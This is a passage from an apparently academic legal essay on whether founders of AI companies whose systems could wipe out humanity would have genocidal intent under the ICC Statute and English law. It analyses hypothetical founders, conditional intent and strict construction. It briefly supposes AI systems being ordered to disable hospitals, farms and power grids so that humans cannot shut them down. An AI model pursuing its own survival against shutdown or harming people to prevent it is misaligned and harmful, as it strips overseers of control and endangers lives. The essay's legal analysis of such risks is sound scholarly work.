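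Clara's response to an easy way of saving people would also help show whether she has genocidal intent. Suppose colleagues email her a proposal for a reserve where ten million people could live safely, using 0.1% of the company's electricity and without slowing its systems down. Since Clara does not mind human survival, she has no reason to oppose it. She would be appallingly careless if she never answered, but she might still have no aim of destroying people. If she paid someone to sabotage the reserve's water supply, however, her interest in profit or successors would no longer explain her actions.

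Bratman's account suggests that Clara's response to learning that humans could survive would also help show what she intended. If engineers found that a new design would let humans live alongside the systems at no extra cost, and Clara ordered them to restore the old one, she would be protecting the outcome she claimed only to foresee. A court would first have to rule out ordinary engineering reasons for her order, such as the new design performing worse.

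Speeches that welcome AI successors are weaker evidence of genocidal intent. So are a small safety budget and a refusal to pause, because a founder who hoped humans would survive might act the same way out of greed, optimism or fear of competitors. Such evidence could still become important if there were also a plan to remove people, since it might explain why a founder approved the plan.

Clara could also end up in Ben's position without disliking humans. At first she expects them to disappear gradually while her systems grow. Later, governments agree to shut the systems down, and she sees that the systems will survive only if humans cannot stop them. She then orders them to disable hospitals, farms and power grids so that nobody remains to interfere. Her final goal has not changed, but her plan now fails if people survive.

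The question would arise earlier if Clara kept a pathogen ready in case governments tried to shut the systems down, even if she hoped never to use it. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the US Supreme Court considered a carjacker whose accomplice would have used his gun if a driver had resisted. The majority held that a conditional intent to kill satisfied a statute requiring an "intent to cause death or serious bodily harm". Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people do not ordinarily use "intent" in this way. International judges would not have to follow the decision, but Clara could not assume that attaching a condition she hoped to avoid would protect her.

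The timing would still matter, as it did at Srebrenica. If Clara released her systems in January and adopted Ben's aim only in March, the prosecutor would have to prove that she committed a genocidal act with that aim in March or later. Her refusal to switch the systems off might count as such an act in some legal systems, but the ICC Statute has no general rule on omissions, so an order she gave in March would make a safer case.

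### Replacement, kindness and strict construction

One objection is that nobody can want a replacement for humanity without wanting humanity removed. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a related claim about people who warn against superintelligence but still hope to build it safely one day. It argues that achieving their utopia would almost certainly entail human extinction.

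The objection succeeds against a founder who aims at *replacement* in the sense used here, a future with AI systems and no humans. The absence of humans is part of that future, so she cannot aim at it without aiming at their absence. The objection fails against Clara, who aims to bring about the successors and expects that humans will disappear. Similarly, a manager who looks for a replacement after a colleague resigns wants someone to do the work, and may be sorry about the resignation. The claim that extinction would "almost certainly" follow from a utopia is a prediction, and even if it is correct, it does not show what the people who hope for that utopia intend.

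This makes a founder's choice of words risky. If Clara tells investors that she is working to replace humanity, a prosecutor can quote that as a statement of her aim. The defence would then have to show that she meant something looser, for example that AI systems would take over most work. Because "replace" is ambiguous, a court should look for what she planned before relying on the word.

Courts treat motive as irrelevant to whether a person has special intent, and there is no good reason to make an exception for benevolence. Anna might believe that human life contains more misery than happiness and want to spare future generations, but she could still have special intent, just as a nurse who kills a patient out of pity still intends the death. Anna has also made the decision for billions of people who want to live. Her motive might affect her sentence, although it is hard to imagine by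 how much.

Kindness can matter as evidence of intent. If Emma spent years trying to make family life easier, that would suggest she did not want the population to disappear. The court would be using her concern for people to determine her aim, not to excuse an aim it had already found.

Clara's strongest defence is the principle of strict construction in Article 22 of the ICC Statute, which requires any ambiguity in the word "intent" to be resolved in her favour. A prosecutor could argue that the law's purpose of protecting groups removes the ambiguity, but international courts have required an aim for decades, and people should be able to rely on that. The ICC should therefore acquit Clara of genocide even if a broader rule would be morally better.

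Anna could invoke the same article over the phrase "as such". Her argument is weaker, because she does aim to physically destroy every protected group, and a judge can convict her without stretching the words "destroy" or "intent". But she would be entitled to the benefit of any remaining doubt about whether "as such" requires her to single out a group.

Clara might not have the same protection everywhere. In England, a judge could read the 2001 Act strictly and still find that it covers her, because it defines intention to include awareness of a consequence. Her lawyers would have to argue that Parliament meant to follow the international case law, and that this broad definition applies to the killings but not to the intent to destroy the group.
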